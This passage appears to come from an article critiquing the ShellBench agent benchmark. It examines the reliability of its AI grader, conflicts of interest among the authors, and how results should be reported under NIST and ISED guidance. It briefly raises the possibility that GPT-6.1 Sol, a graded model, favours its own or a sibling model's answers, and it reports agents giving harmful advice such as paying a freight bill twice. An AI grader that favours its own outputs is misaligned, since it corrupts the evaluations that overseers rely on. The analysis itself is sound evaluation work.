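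Other failures are closer to what most people would call unsafe. In a task about freight charges, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, though the agent only gave advice, so a careful user could still have caught the mistake. ShellBench does not rate how severe a failure is, so readers cannot work out a rate of severe failures from the 15.7%.

### The grader and the authors

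GPT-6.1 Sol grades 90 of the 100 tasks and is also one of the three leading models. To check its grading, Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of 290 criteria without seeing Sol's verdicts. The human graders gave a clear verdict on 278 of these, and Sol's verdict matched theirs on 250, or 89.9%.

Sol's passes were more reliable than its fails. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails. If people would overturn 7 of every 17 safety fails, many of the 8,340 attempts may not have violated a safety criterion.

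The total may still be about right, because Sol also misses some failures. It fails 6% of all safety criteria. Applying the rates from the sample gives

0.06 × 10/17 + 0.94 × 3/84 ≈ 3.5% + 3.4% = 6.9%

On these numbers, Sol's rate of 6% is close to the 6.9% that people would find, but Sol catches only about half of the real failures. A sample with 17 fails and 3 missed failures is far too small to rely on, but it shows how a total can look plausible even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong.

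Agreement on single criteria also doesn't show how often a whole task gets the right grade, since one wrong verdict out of seven or eight can turn a pass into a fail. Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole tasks. In a separate check, they repeated the automated grading of 40 unchanged submissions, and six received both a pass and a fail.

None of this shows whether Sol favours its own answers, or those of Astra, which comes from the same company. The 14 tasks that Koc and colleagues left out of the regrading, ten of which have code tests, offer a weak clue. The published averages imply that Fable 5.2 passed about 76% of attempts at these, Sol 74% and Astra 72%. With only 14 tasks, the reversed order could easily be chance. In a better test, a model from another company, or people who don't know which model wrote each answer, would grade the same sample from all three.

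Sol also tried each task during the review, as did Opus 5.5, which may put both at a disadvantage. If reviewers dropped tasks that these two found easy, both would score lower on the remaining tasks than models that had no part in the selection.

Many of the authors have potential conflicts of interest. Six of the 22 maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, and the lead author works for the foundation behind it. Many of the others work for Parsewave, which has made training tasks for leading AI companies. Amazon Web Services sponsored the computing. The paper discloses all of this and reports results unfavourable to OpenClaw, including the highest average cost, the slowest runs and the fall to fourth place. Google makes one of the models, and its Kaggle team ran the tasks planned for release and helped check early results.

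### The result in about 150 words

Here is Astra's result with the details that a reader would need. The word "missing" marks what the paper leaves out.

> GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts at ShellBench's 100 everyday tasks between 7 and 20 November 2026. To pass, it had to meet every correctness and safety criterion. The score is an average across low, medium and high effort and five harnesses with default tools, ranging from 55.4% in Claude Code to 65.3% in Pi. Given three attempts at a task, Astra succeeded at least once 75.1% of the time and all three times 48.8% of the time. The estimated cost was $1.10 per attempt, or $1.76 per success, excluding grading. Astra failed a safety criterion in 9.4% of attempts, but the ShellBench paper does not report how many failures were severe. It also does not state the limits on tokens, money and time or whether Astra had internet access,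 and it reports neither a contamination check nor an uncertainty interval for similar tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also being tested, graded 90 of the tasks. It agreed with people on 89.9% of sampled criteria, but the paper does not report its accuracy on whole tasks. The OpenClaw Foundation, Parsewave and others ran the tests, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the computing. Six of the paper's 22 authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses.

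The 62.5% is an average over five harnesses, so it does not describe any single system. A report for someone who uses Codex would begin with 64.7% and give 54.7% as the rate of three successes in three attempts. It would give the cost as $0.83 per attempt and $1.28 per success. It would also add the rate of at least one success to the missing items, because the paper gives that rate only as an average over harnesses.

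### Official reporting guidance

The draft guide that NIST published in January 2026 covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. The NIST centre that wrote the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, so a final version may appear under that name.

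Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises the draft's advice on reporting. Testers should give confidence intervals or standard errors and should not stretch a result beyond what the test covered. Canada's innovation ministry gives a fuller list of what a report should contain in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. ShellBench meets some of these requirements and only partly meets others:

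| What the guidance asks for | Where | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the test and the use it should inform | ISED | Given: to help people choose a model and harness for personal use |
| Model version and settings | ISED | Given, along with harness versions |
| A check of automatic grading against people, on a representative sample | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Given for single criteria, but not for whole tasks |
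| Confidence intervals or standard errors | ISED; NIST's draft, according to Smith | Given for some differences in safety, but not for the pass rates |
| Conflicts of interest | ISED | Affiliations and sponsor given |

The 150-word report leaves out the purpose of the test, which ISED puts first, but one more sentence would fix that. ISED also wants testers to explain what they have withheld. Koc and colleagues do this for the user requests, which they keep private to protect the people who made them.

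ShellBench concludes in its summary that the choice of harness had little effect on performance. A version qualified as NIST advises would be: "Averaged over 11 models, the five harnesses scored within 2.4 points of one another, but individual models varied by up to 17.9 points." It is only slightly longer, and a user of Muse Wonder Full who read it would know to check the harness.

The 150-word report also includes the cost of a success, the results of repeated attempts and a count of severe failures, none of which ISED's minimum list asks for. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers asked NIST to cover repeated attempts and severe failures. They say the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and mentions that high-stakes assessments may focus on worst-case behaviour. They want every tester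 to repeat tasks and to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. They also support the draft's suggestion that testers release transcripts, because people need the full record of an attempt to find harmful steps that the final score misses.

ShellBench already repeats its tasks. To report severity as well, Koc and colleagues would have to go back through the 8,340 attempts that failed on safety and separate the notes that left out the school pickup from the advice to pay a freight bill twice.
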